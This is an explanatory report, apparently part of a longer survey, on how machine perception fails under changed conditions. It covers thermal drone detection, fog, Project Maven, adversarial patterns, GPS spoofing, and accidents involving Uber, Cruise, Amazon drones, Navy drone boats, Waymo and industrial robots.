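Changing the camera can be enough to make a detector less accurate. Lenhard, Kels and Koch of the German Aerospace Center tested this in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), using footage of the same drone flights from two thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light. The scores are again average precision, here on a scale from 0 to 1 and with a lenient rule for box placement. A detector trained on the first camera's images scored 0.614 on the second camera's, close to the 0.625 of a detector trained for the second camera. But a detector trained on the second camera's images scored 0.459 on the first camera's, compared with 0.690 for one trained for the first camera. The cameras also had different viewpoints and fields of view, so the sensors weren't the only difference between the two sets of images.

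Thermal cameras process their images before displaying them, and this processing caused some detection failures. On-screen characters set off false detections. In one sequence, a detector lost a drone that was still visible after an abrupt change in contrast. The choice of training data mattered more than the choice of detector. On one test set, seven detectors trained on the same data scored between 0.648 and 0.759, while one detector trained separately on five different datasets scored between 0.131 and 0.747.

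Even without a change of dataset, the detector that missed the fewest drones still missed 42 per cent of them, and more than a third of its reports were false. Another detector made false reports only 3 per cent of the time but missed 54 per cent of the drones. It missed 12 per cent of drones over water and 68 per cent in urban scenes. When a drone was about as warm as its surroundings, the miss rate rose from 38 to 65 per cent.

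For fog, the most detailed figures come from Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*. They took clear footage of drones from Anti-UAV300, a public dataset, and added ten levels of artificial fog. Because everything else in the pictures stayed the same, any loss came from the fog. One detector had trained only on clear images, and the other on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones. The scores are average precision with a stricter rule for box placement:

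| Fog | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| Lightest level | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| Fifth level | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| Thickest level | 0.022 | 0.093 |

Most of the loss came by the third fog level, where the detector trained on clear images found only 38 per cent of the drones, down from 92 per cent in clear air. A test that compared only clear air with thick fog would not show how soon the detector fails. The boxes it still drew were about as accurate as before, so the fog mainly made it miss drones.

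Training on foggy images improved the detector's score at every level of fog and lowered it by about 9 per cent in clear air, which seems worthwhile for an airport that is often foggy. The detector still performed poorly in the thickest fog. The exact numbers depend on how the fog was generated. It was densest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were. With evenly spread fog, the detector trained on clear images scored 0.114 at the thickest level instead of 0.022, though its score again fell fastest in light fog.

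Real weather also changes the objects themselves. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) shows a drone's view of a snowy, foggy scene in which every tested method missed the buses because they had snow on top. This single illustrative scene doesn't establish a miss rate, but artificial fog leaves out this kind of covariate shift.

### Project Maven and the snow

Snow also caused trouble for Project Maven, the best-known military recognition system, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video because its analysts could not keep up with the footage. In Somalia, its early detections flickered on and off because the software judged each frame separately, and analysts soon stopped using it. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the project, described this to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. She also said that an algorithm later spotted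 a person there hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

Maven's first training images came mainly from the Middle East and Afghanistan, according to ARI, an American AI policy group. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the software was not adapted "to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks", Manson says in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). American staff collected new satellite images, had the algorithms retrained overnight and began to find the Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. ARI points out that the original software had no bug, but nobody had designed it for these inputs.

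In 2024, Bloomberg published the best-known accuracy figures for Maven. According to Nordot, a news-sharing site that relayed them, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow. These figures are too old to show how the software performs today, and they don't include how many harmless objects Maven mistook for tanks. Still, the drop in snow is consistent with the laboratory results.

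Putting recognition software on the drones themselves has been harder. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the American attack drones she investigated, although Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She told Hendrix that one reason was sea spray, because drops on the lens of a small boat drone could interrupt its tracking of a ship. Other reasons were late software and quarrels between suppliers.

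### Deliberate deception

An opponent can cause all these errors deliberately. A decoy, such as an inflatable tank, causes a false positive, and camouflage causes a false negative. Patterns on a surface can also make software mislabel an object that a person would recognise at once. Researchers call this last kind of input adversarial. It works because a classifier adds up small contributions from thousands of pixels, so many slight changes that push in the same direction can alter the result. An opponent with access to the training data may tamper with that instead, which ARI lists as a separate danger called data poisoning.

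John Hudson reported in the Washington Post in August 2022 that, according to Ukrainian officials, Ukraine's wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The Russians had seen the copies through drone cameras. The case shows that decoys can deceive people, but it is little evidence of how well image-recognition software would have done. ARI argues for keeping a person in or on the loop because people can recognise attacks that fool algorithms. This is a good argument for a stop sign with tape on it, but a weaker one for a wooden rocket launcher, which was built to fool people.

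The best-known physical tests of adversarial patterns involve road signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier misread the sign in all the laboratory images and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. But that classifier received pictures already cropped to the sign. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested altered signs from an early version of the study on two detectors, which have to find the sign in the whole scene. They reported that both still detected the signs.

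Eykholt's group then designed stickers to stop an object detector from recognising a stop sign. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), the detector missed the sign in over 85 per cent of the frames of an indoor video and in 63.5 per cent of frames outdoors.

Laboratory results therefore carry over only partly to the field. The attacks were less effective outdoors, and one that worked on a classifier failed on detectors. The researchers also had a copy of the software they were attacking, which an enemy army may lack, and a camera on a high-flying drone would capture far less detail than one approaching a road sign. But ARI expects military systems to face rival intelligence services with the resources to find their weaknesses. A pattern that works one time in three could also be worth using if it requires only paint. These tests are eight or nine years old and concern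 road signs, so a success rate for current military systems can't be inferred from them.

Spoofing deceives a machine's satellite-navigation receiver, which works out its position from the timing of signals from several satellites. Jamming drowns out those signals, and the receiver normally detects the loss. Spoofing replaces them with plausible false ones, so the receiver reports a wrong position with no sign of a fault. In June 2012 Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this at White Sands, New Mexico, with official permission. They sent false signals to a hovering helicopter drone, which dropped towards the ground until a safety pilot took manual control. Even a perfect camera and classifier would not have prevented the drop. The drone used a civilian receiver, and military signals are encrypted, which makes them much harder to imitate.

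### Broader training data and more sensors

The obvious remedy is to train on more varied data. Real pictures of tanks in snow or drones in fog are scarce, so developers often generate synthetic ones. This works surprisingly well for bad weather. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites a comparison in which training on bad-weather images was generally more effective than cleaning up the images before detection.

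Synthetic data covers only the variation its makers thought of. *SimD3* (2026) presents a set of computer-generated images of drones and birds for training detectors to tell the two apart. According to the paper, performance on unseen real datasets "remains challenging", especially when a drone fills only a few pixels.

Another remedy is to combine sensors that fail for different reasons. Fog blinds a camera but does little to a microphone. Suppose a camera misses 40 per cent of drones and a microphone misses 30 per cent, and an alarm sounds if either detects one. If the misses are independent,

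share of drones that both miss = 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 per cent

The false alarms also add up. If the camera gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of minutes with no drone and the microphone in 2 per cent, the pair gives one in about 3 per cent. Their misses are seldom fully independent, because a distant drone is both hard to see and hard to hear.

Other types of sensor also face distribution shift. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) set the thresholds of several microphone-based detectors to give false alarms on 1 per cent of background recordings. The rate hardly changed on a new collection of traffic noise, but it rose to between 1.9 and 2.5 per cent on a more varied collection of sounds. This is a mild loss compared with that of the cameras, but it would still roughly double the number of false alarms. The detectors that were best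 at recognising unfamiliar drones also tended to raise more false alarms.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

No training set can cover everything, so engineers also try to make systems detect inputs that are unlike the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. One of the simplest methods, which Hodge and colleagues trace to Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, flags an input as unfamiliar if the classifier's highest softmax probability is below a threshold. The idea is that this probability tends to be lower for strange objects than for familiar ones, even if it is still too high. Engineers might set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images pass.

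With a threshold of 0.9, the harvester from the earlier example would pass as a tank, because its highest probability was 0.936. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant, 2018) tested the method on a classifier for small everyday photographs. With the threshold set to pass 95 per cent of familiar images, the method missed 34.7 per cent of unfamiliar ones. The paper's improved version cut this to 4.3 per cent. The unfamiliar images were benchmark photographs of quite different subjects, and a snow-covered tank or an unusual lorry is likely to be harder to separate from the training data.

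The 5 per cent of familiar images that don't pass cause false alarms. On a drone that checks ten frames a second, that would mean one every two seconds on average. Engineers can lower the threshold to reduce false alarms, but then more unfamiliar objects go unflagged, just as with a gun detector.

Better methods, such as measuring an input's distance from the training examples, cannot catch every harmful shift either. A detector that looks only at the inputs cannot notice a concept shift, because P(x) has not changed and it raises flags exactly as often as before. Someone has to tell the system when the warehouse starts its night shift. A label shift shows up only in the totals over many images, because each image looks familiar on its own. Decoys can also escape these methods, because the more closely a decoy resembles the real target, the more familiar it looks.

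A classifier may be right about an unfamiliar input, such as a lorry in an odd colour, and wrong about an ordinary lorry because of a gap in its training. Hodge and colleagues cite a test of 20 detection methods, many of which could not distinguish familiar inputs that the classifier had mislabelled from unfamiliar ones. The distinction matters for the response, which may be to call a person or switch to a simpler controller, as runtime monitors do.

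Some shifts are easier to catch without looking at the image. A radar aircraft records the angle from which it views the ground, and its operators can know which angles the training images cover for each vehicle. Shaya proposes comparing the two and passing the image to an analyst whenever the difference is large. In his tests, accuracy fell by 15 to 20 percentage points for every 15 degrees of difference, so this check would have caught many of the errors. It needs no new network, but it covers only the viewing angle, and other changes, such as snow, would need their own checks.

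## From fault to accident in drones and driverless vehicles

A wrong label from a fixed camera leads to a wrong alert, which someone can still cancel. In a car or a drone, software steers or brakes based on the label within a second or two. Whether the mistake causes an accident depends on how that software responds and whether anything else on board can catch the error.

### From a label to a movement

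In a driverless car, a tracker links detections of the same object from one moment to the next and calculates its velocity. A predictor uses the velocity and the object's label to estimate where the object will go. A planner then picks a path and speed to avoid it.

Suppose a car's sensors detect a woman 6 metres to the left of the car's path. Half a second later she is 5.3 metres from it. Then

velocity = (6 − 5.3) / 0.5 = 1.4 metres per second

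time until she reaches the path = 5.3 / 1.4 ≈ 3.8 seconds

If the car will reach the same point in about 3.8 seconds, the planner has to slow down. Small errors grow along the way, because

error in predicted position = error in velocity × time ahead

An error of 0.4 metres per second shifts a prediction for four seconds ahead by 1.6 metres, which could place the woman's predicted position on the pavement instead of in front of the car. The problem is worse if the tracker wrongly treats the second detection as a new object, because it then has only one position for that object and cannot calculate a velocity. If the predictor treats such an object as stationary, it will predict that the woman stays 5.3 metres from the path, which gives the planner no reason to brake.

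### The Uber crash in Tempe

Something very like this happened on the night of March 18, 2018, when a test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own self-driving software, and a safety driver sat at the wheel. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

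| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Car and driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | None yet | None | Driver looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her; speed 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | No change |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | No change |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Along the next lane or standing still | No change |
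| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No change |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Too late to steer around her; one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Driver looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
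| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Driver turns the wheel; speed 39 mph |

The car recorded no sensor faults, and it tracked something at Herzberg's position until the crash. But whenever the software changed the object's label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. When a label lasted long enough for the software to calculate her velocity, it predicted that she would follow the traffic lane, as a vehicle or cyclist normally would. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from the movements of someone it had consistently labelled a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

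At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass Herzberg on the right, which would have been reasonable if she had been stationary. She was walking from left to right, so the car would have steered towards the place she was about to reach.

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking very abruptly. It then held off braking for one second, or until the driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The software did not warn the driver when the delay began.

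When the delay started, the car was moving at about 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. The recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping at the maximum permitted braking would have taken

19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

so the car could no longer stop in time. Full braking from that moment would still have reduced the speed at impact to

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second

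or about 18 mph instead of 39. This is a best case, because brakes need time to reach full force and Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. But the software was not designed to brake hard merely to soften a crash. If full braking could not prevent the collision, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually.

Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented Herzberg's death, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system active and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real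 result would probably have been somewhat worse.

That left the driver to prevent the crash, but she had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data show no interaction in the last 19 minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The order of blame is debatable because Uber had relied mainly on one person to catch errors it expected its software to make.

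Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes and to brake fully even if a crash is unavoidable. It also left Volvo's system on. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact, but this was the company's own estimate for a crash its engineers had already studied.

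### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

The software in Tempe failed to brake, whereas a driverless car in San Francisco braked on October 2, 2023, and then moved when it should have stayed still. A human driver hit a woman and fled, and the impact threw her in front of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then pulled over with her pinned between its wheels and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), as Fortune (2024) reported. She survived with severe injuries.

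After a GM Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian, its software classified the crash as a side impact, and the car dragged her 20 feet. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises a study by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which found that the car had failed to detect the woman's location, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and miscalculated its own position. Because of these errors, it kept driving instead of making an emergency stop.

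Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, because a car that stays in a traffic lane blocks the road and the next driver may run into it. But pulling over is dangerous when someone is under the car, and the software did it because its description of the crash was wrong. A rule that kept the car still whenever it could not locate a person it had just hit would have prevented the dragging, but it would also have left more lanes blocked.

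Cruise and GM paid for the published investigations. Both companies were clients of Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, as the legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out. These ties matter less for the technical findings, which were unflattering to Cruise, than for whether the company hid anything. Cruise played or tried to play a video of the dragging at meetings with officials, but its staff did not mention the dragging aloud, even when connection problems kept officials from seeing it. The law firm found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead them. Cruise admitted that it "fell woefully short" of its own expectations and apologised to the woman and the regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

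### Amazon's delivery drones

A single wrong measurement can have the same effect as a wrong label. On December 16, 2024, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone was returning to its landing pad in light rain at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. At 217 feet (66 metres), it cut power to all six propellers and fell. A second drone did the same at 183 feet four minutes later, and nobody was hurt, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in The Star as *Amazon removed backup landing sensors before drone crashes* (2025).

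A drone has to switch off its propellers after it lands, and both drones did so in midair because their software wrongly registered them as being on the ground. They measured altitude with lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's finding that a recent software update had led to an improper altitude reading. The update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain.

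Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal "squat switches" that gave it a second way to detect a landing by confirming contact with the ground (DroneXL, 2025). Three people familiar with the drones told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading. In *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025), a reprint of the Bloomberg story, a spokesperson said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She added that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors. The company has a point that a new part can bring new faults, but a switch that closes only under the drone's weight would not have closed at 217 feet, even in heavy rain. If the software had required both signals before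 cutting the power, both drones would probably have kept flying.

The MK30 had other accidents. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that two of the drones collided at Pendleton in September 2024, during tests of flight with a failed engine, and that the NTSB investigated another collision there in February 2025. By then Amazon had paused deliveries because, it said, desert dust in Arizona might interfere with the altitude sensors. Flights resumed in April. In October two drones hit the same obstacle in Arizona, and in November one hit a cable in Waco, Texas. Flying's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* reports that another hit an apartment building in Richardson, near Dallas, in early 2026. The accidents from October onward happened in public places, not on a test range, but they may have had different causes from the crashes in the rain.

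### Military drones and drone boats

The public evidence about military faults is thinner. The Reuters journalist David Jeans obtained videos of a US Navy test off California in July 2025 in which one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit the first one's side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water.

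A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from another supplier. Such breakdowns could occur even if each product passed its own tests. This account rests on one anonymous source, and the Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

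In another exercise that May, the Navy was launching 30 drone boats that used Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril, when boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Crews spent the night towing them to shore. According to a Wall Street Journal article of November 27, 2025, quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force" unless someone corrected the software's configuration at once. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Idling is a sensible default for a boat that receives commands it cannot accept, much as pulling over is for a car after a minor crash, but here it left boats drifting in the way of others.

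In November 2025 one of Anduril's Altius drones nosedived 8,000 feet (2.4 kilometres) into the ground at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and a second spiralled down in a separate test, according to an Air Force summary that Reuters obtained for *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Earlier, Russian jamming of satellite navigation had caused problems for the company's Ghost drones in Ukraine. An updated model, the Ghost X, spun out of control during a US Army exercise in Germany in January 2025. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed.

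These incidents should not all count as failures of AI. A bad rotor is a mechanical fault, jamming is an attack, and nobody has published the cause of the Altius crashes. Anduril called them "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said that failing in tests is an intentional part of development. This is a fair defence of testing, but it doesn't include a failure rate. The company told Reuters that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but gave no details of the results, and Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed.

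### Why identical machines fail together

Two Amazon drones fell within four minutes of each other because they had the same update and met the same rain. If two machines each fail on 1 per cent of missions, and their failures are independent, then

probability that both fail = 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

If every failure comes from a fault they share, one fails whenever the other does, and the probability that both fail is 1 in 100.

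Most pairs of machines fall somewhere in between. Suppose that a tenth of the failures come from a shared fault, so that it strikes both machines on 0.1 per cent of missions, and that each also fails separately on 0.9 per cent. Then

probability that both fail ≈ 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900. Sharing only a tenth of their faults makes the machines about eleven times as likely to fail together as independent ones. A spare drone with the same software is therefore a much weaker backup than it appears. A spare sensor has the same weakness. A second lidar with the same software would probably have misread the same rain, whereas the MK27's switches worked on a different principle.

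In a large fleet, sharing a fault leaves the average number of failures unchanged but makes the worst day far worse. If each of 829 cars has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, about eight fail per day on average. If the failures are independent, the number hardly ever passes 20. If they all come from one shared fault, no car fails on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day all 829 fail. An operator with ten tow trucks could cope with the first fleet nearly all the time. With the second, the operator could go months without a failure and then have far more failed cars than it could handle.

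### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had 829 cars in the affected area when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as drivers are supposed to. Sometimes the car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The company explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up and cars stood waiting in traffic.

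Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 5. If a power cut raises incoming requests to 15 a minute, the queue grows by 5 a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait another half hour. These numbers are invented because at a hearing in March 2026 Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

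*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects. By Waymo's count, its cars made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, and 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary reports these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but there were fewer cars than that. Staff had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. One stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, most of it on hold.

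The SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. It has records of 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, up from 6 the Saturday before, and considers this an undercount. All of this could happen without any component breaking, because each car was following a cautious rule and hundreds of them needed the same few people at the same time.

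Waymo apologised and sent its whole fleet an update that gives the cars information about power cuts, so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. Such an update can correct every car within days, which no training course could do for human drivers, but a faulty one can spread just as fast, as it did to Amazon's drones.

The next mass stall came on July 4, 2026, when more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other major events, including World Cup matches. In November the company paused service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

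Waymo's cars shared another fault in freeway roadworks, which the company's first fix did not correct. In the spring of 2026, cars drove past closure signs into construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides and issued a recall. The rides resumed in late July. Between October 1 and November 9, cars entered closed lanes 11 more times, and one drove briefly onto the shoulder to get around police who were slowing traffic. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November. The remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. A second recall, issued the same day, covered cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

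### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's cars nevertheless appear to crash much less than people do. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company counts 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. For injury crashes involving pedestrians, the reduction is 93 per cent. The figures appear in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, an article in Fortune. The calculation behind such a percentage is

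reduction = 1 − (driverless crashes per mile / human crashes per mile)

An 82 per cent reduction means that Waymo's cars had 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes counted whether or not the Waymo car was at fault.

The human crash rate used for comparison is hard to estimate. It has to come from similar roads, because there are more crashes per mile in a busy city centre than on an empty road. People also leave many minor crashes unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are, while a robotaxi's sensors record nearly everything. Comparing only crashes with injuries reduces this problem. Choosing a different human benchmark could change the percentage by several points, but the benchmark would have to be more than five times the true human rate to erase an 82 per cent reduction.

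Serious crashes are so rare that chance also affects the result. Suppose driverless cars had 3 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 60. A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average anywhere between about 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction could lie between 85 and 99 per cent, which would still be a large improvement. The part on testing discusses how many miles a company needs to show that its cars cause fewer deaths.

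Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised a different problem with Sataua. Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the 270 million miles were driven by versions that no longer exist. The latest version may be better than the average, or an update may have made it worse in a situation that hasn't come up yet. The figures also come from Waymo, and they cover the cars together with the remote staff who help them. They cannot be applied to other makers' cars.

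A crash rate also leaves out near misses and harm caused without a collision. It does not count the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late in San Francisco, or a car that enters a construction zone and misses the workers. So California's Department of Motor Vehicles did not contradict Waymo's figures when it barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, and called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo had carried passengers on California's freeways only since November 2025, with one long interruption, so a record built up over many years is weaker evidence about safety on freeways than on city streets.

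## Industrial robots and the control of plants and power grids

For decades, factories protected people from robots mainly by keeping the robots in cages. Cameras and learned software now let some robots work outside them. Operators of chemical plants and power grids use similar software for advice, and in a few places it controls the valves directly.

### Caged robots and robots with cameras

To program a traditional robot arm on a car assembly line, a programmer moves it to each point on its route and stores the joint angles. The arm then repeats those motions thousands of times a day, whether or not anything is in the way. A fence keeps people out, and a switch cuts power to the motors when someone opens the gate. Safety depends on the fence, the switch and the discipline of the people who have a key.

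A robot with learned vision, such as one that unloads mixed parcels, works out a new motion each time from what its camera shows, so even someone who has watched it for an hour can't predict its next move. If it shares the floor with people, something also has to detect them, either another vision system or a laser scanner that stops the arm when any object comes too close. Failing to detect a person is far more serious than misjudging a parcel, because the robot may break the person's arm rather than just drop a parcel.

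Real installations mix these features. Many robots with learned vision still work inside cages. Many that work beside people have no cameras, but move slowly and stop when sensors in their joints register resistance.

### How robots injure people

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) provides the best count of deaths in the United States. Layne, of NIOSH, the government's occupational-safety institute, searched the national records of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and then read each case. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 34 and mobile robots in the other seven. In 32 cases, the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power.

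At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. The task is known in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Such jobs are dangerous because a robot that has stopped may only be waiting for a signal. Once the worker pulls out the jammed part or wipes the sensor, the signal arrives and the program continues. In one case Layne describes, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck the worker. The standard precaution is lockout, which means switching off the power and padlocking the switch so nobody can turn it back on.

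Mobile robots can restart in the same way. In December 2015, the raised forks of a driverless forklift came down on a 45-year-old warehouse coordinator at a water-bottling plant, according to eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018). Strips of plastic torn from pallet wrapping often blocked these vehicles' sensors. Layne mentions what appears to be the same accident, saying that the vehicle reactivated while the worker was trying to remove debris from it.

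American deaths stayed at seven to nine every five or six years over the period, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that each robot became less dangerous, but it can't establish that, because the deaths are American and the installations are worldwide. Most of the deaths appear to have involved traditional robots, so the count is also weak evidence about learned vision.

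Nobody seems to have published an equally careful national count for later years. *Accident Search Results*, from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, lists deaths up to February 2024, when a robot arm crushed an employee's chest. But the list comes from a keyword search and includes a death from natural causes. Similar accidents still happen elsewhere. Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026), a list of workplace deaths in one Japanese prefecture, includes a temporary worker who leaned into a welding line in June 2025 to check the equipment. A transfer robot pinned him against a welding fixture, and he died the following January.

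Injuries are much more common than deaths. Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 severe robot accidents in reports to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of them, mostly amputating fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mainly breaking legs and feet. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing.

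*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of cases, with 1,076 insurance claims. Of these, 85 per cent involved no more than a week off work. "Robot-related" covers much more than being hit by a robot. Contact with an object or equipment accounted for 58 per cent of the claims. Another fifth came from overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and a tenth came from falls, slips and trips.

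Yearly claims fell by 51 per cent over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues tentatively credit better safety standards and technology, which is plausible, but they don't divide the claims by the number of robots or of people working near them. They also class three-quarters of the claims as involving collaboration with a robot. This figure shouldn't be taken as evidence against the newer robots built to work beside people, because reviewers assigned the label from accident descriptions of one to three sentences, more than half of which didn't reveal whether the robot was in a cage.

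### The death in South Korea

On November 7, 2023, a robot killed a man in his 40s at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check the machine, which lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets. Its arm grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) relayed an early report from the news agency Yonhap that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes, which would make the accident an error of machine vision.

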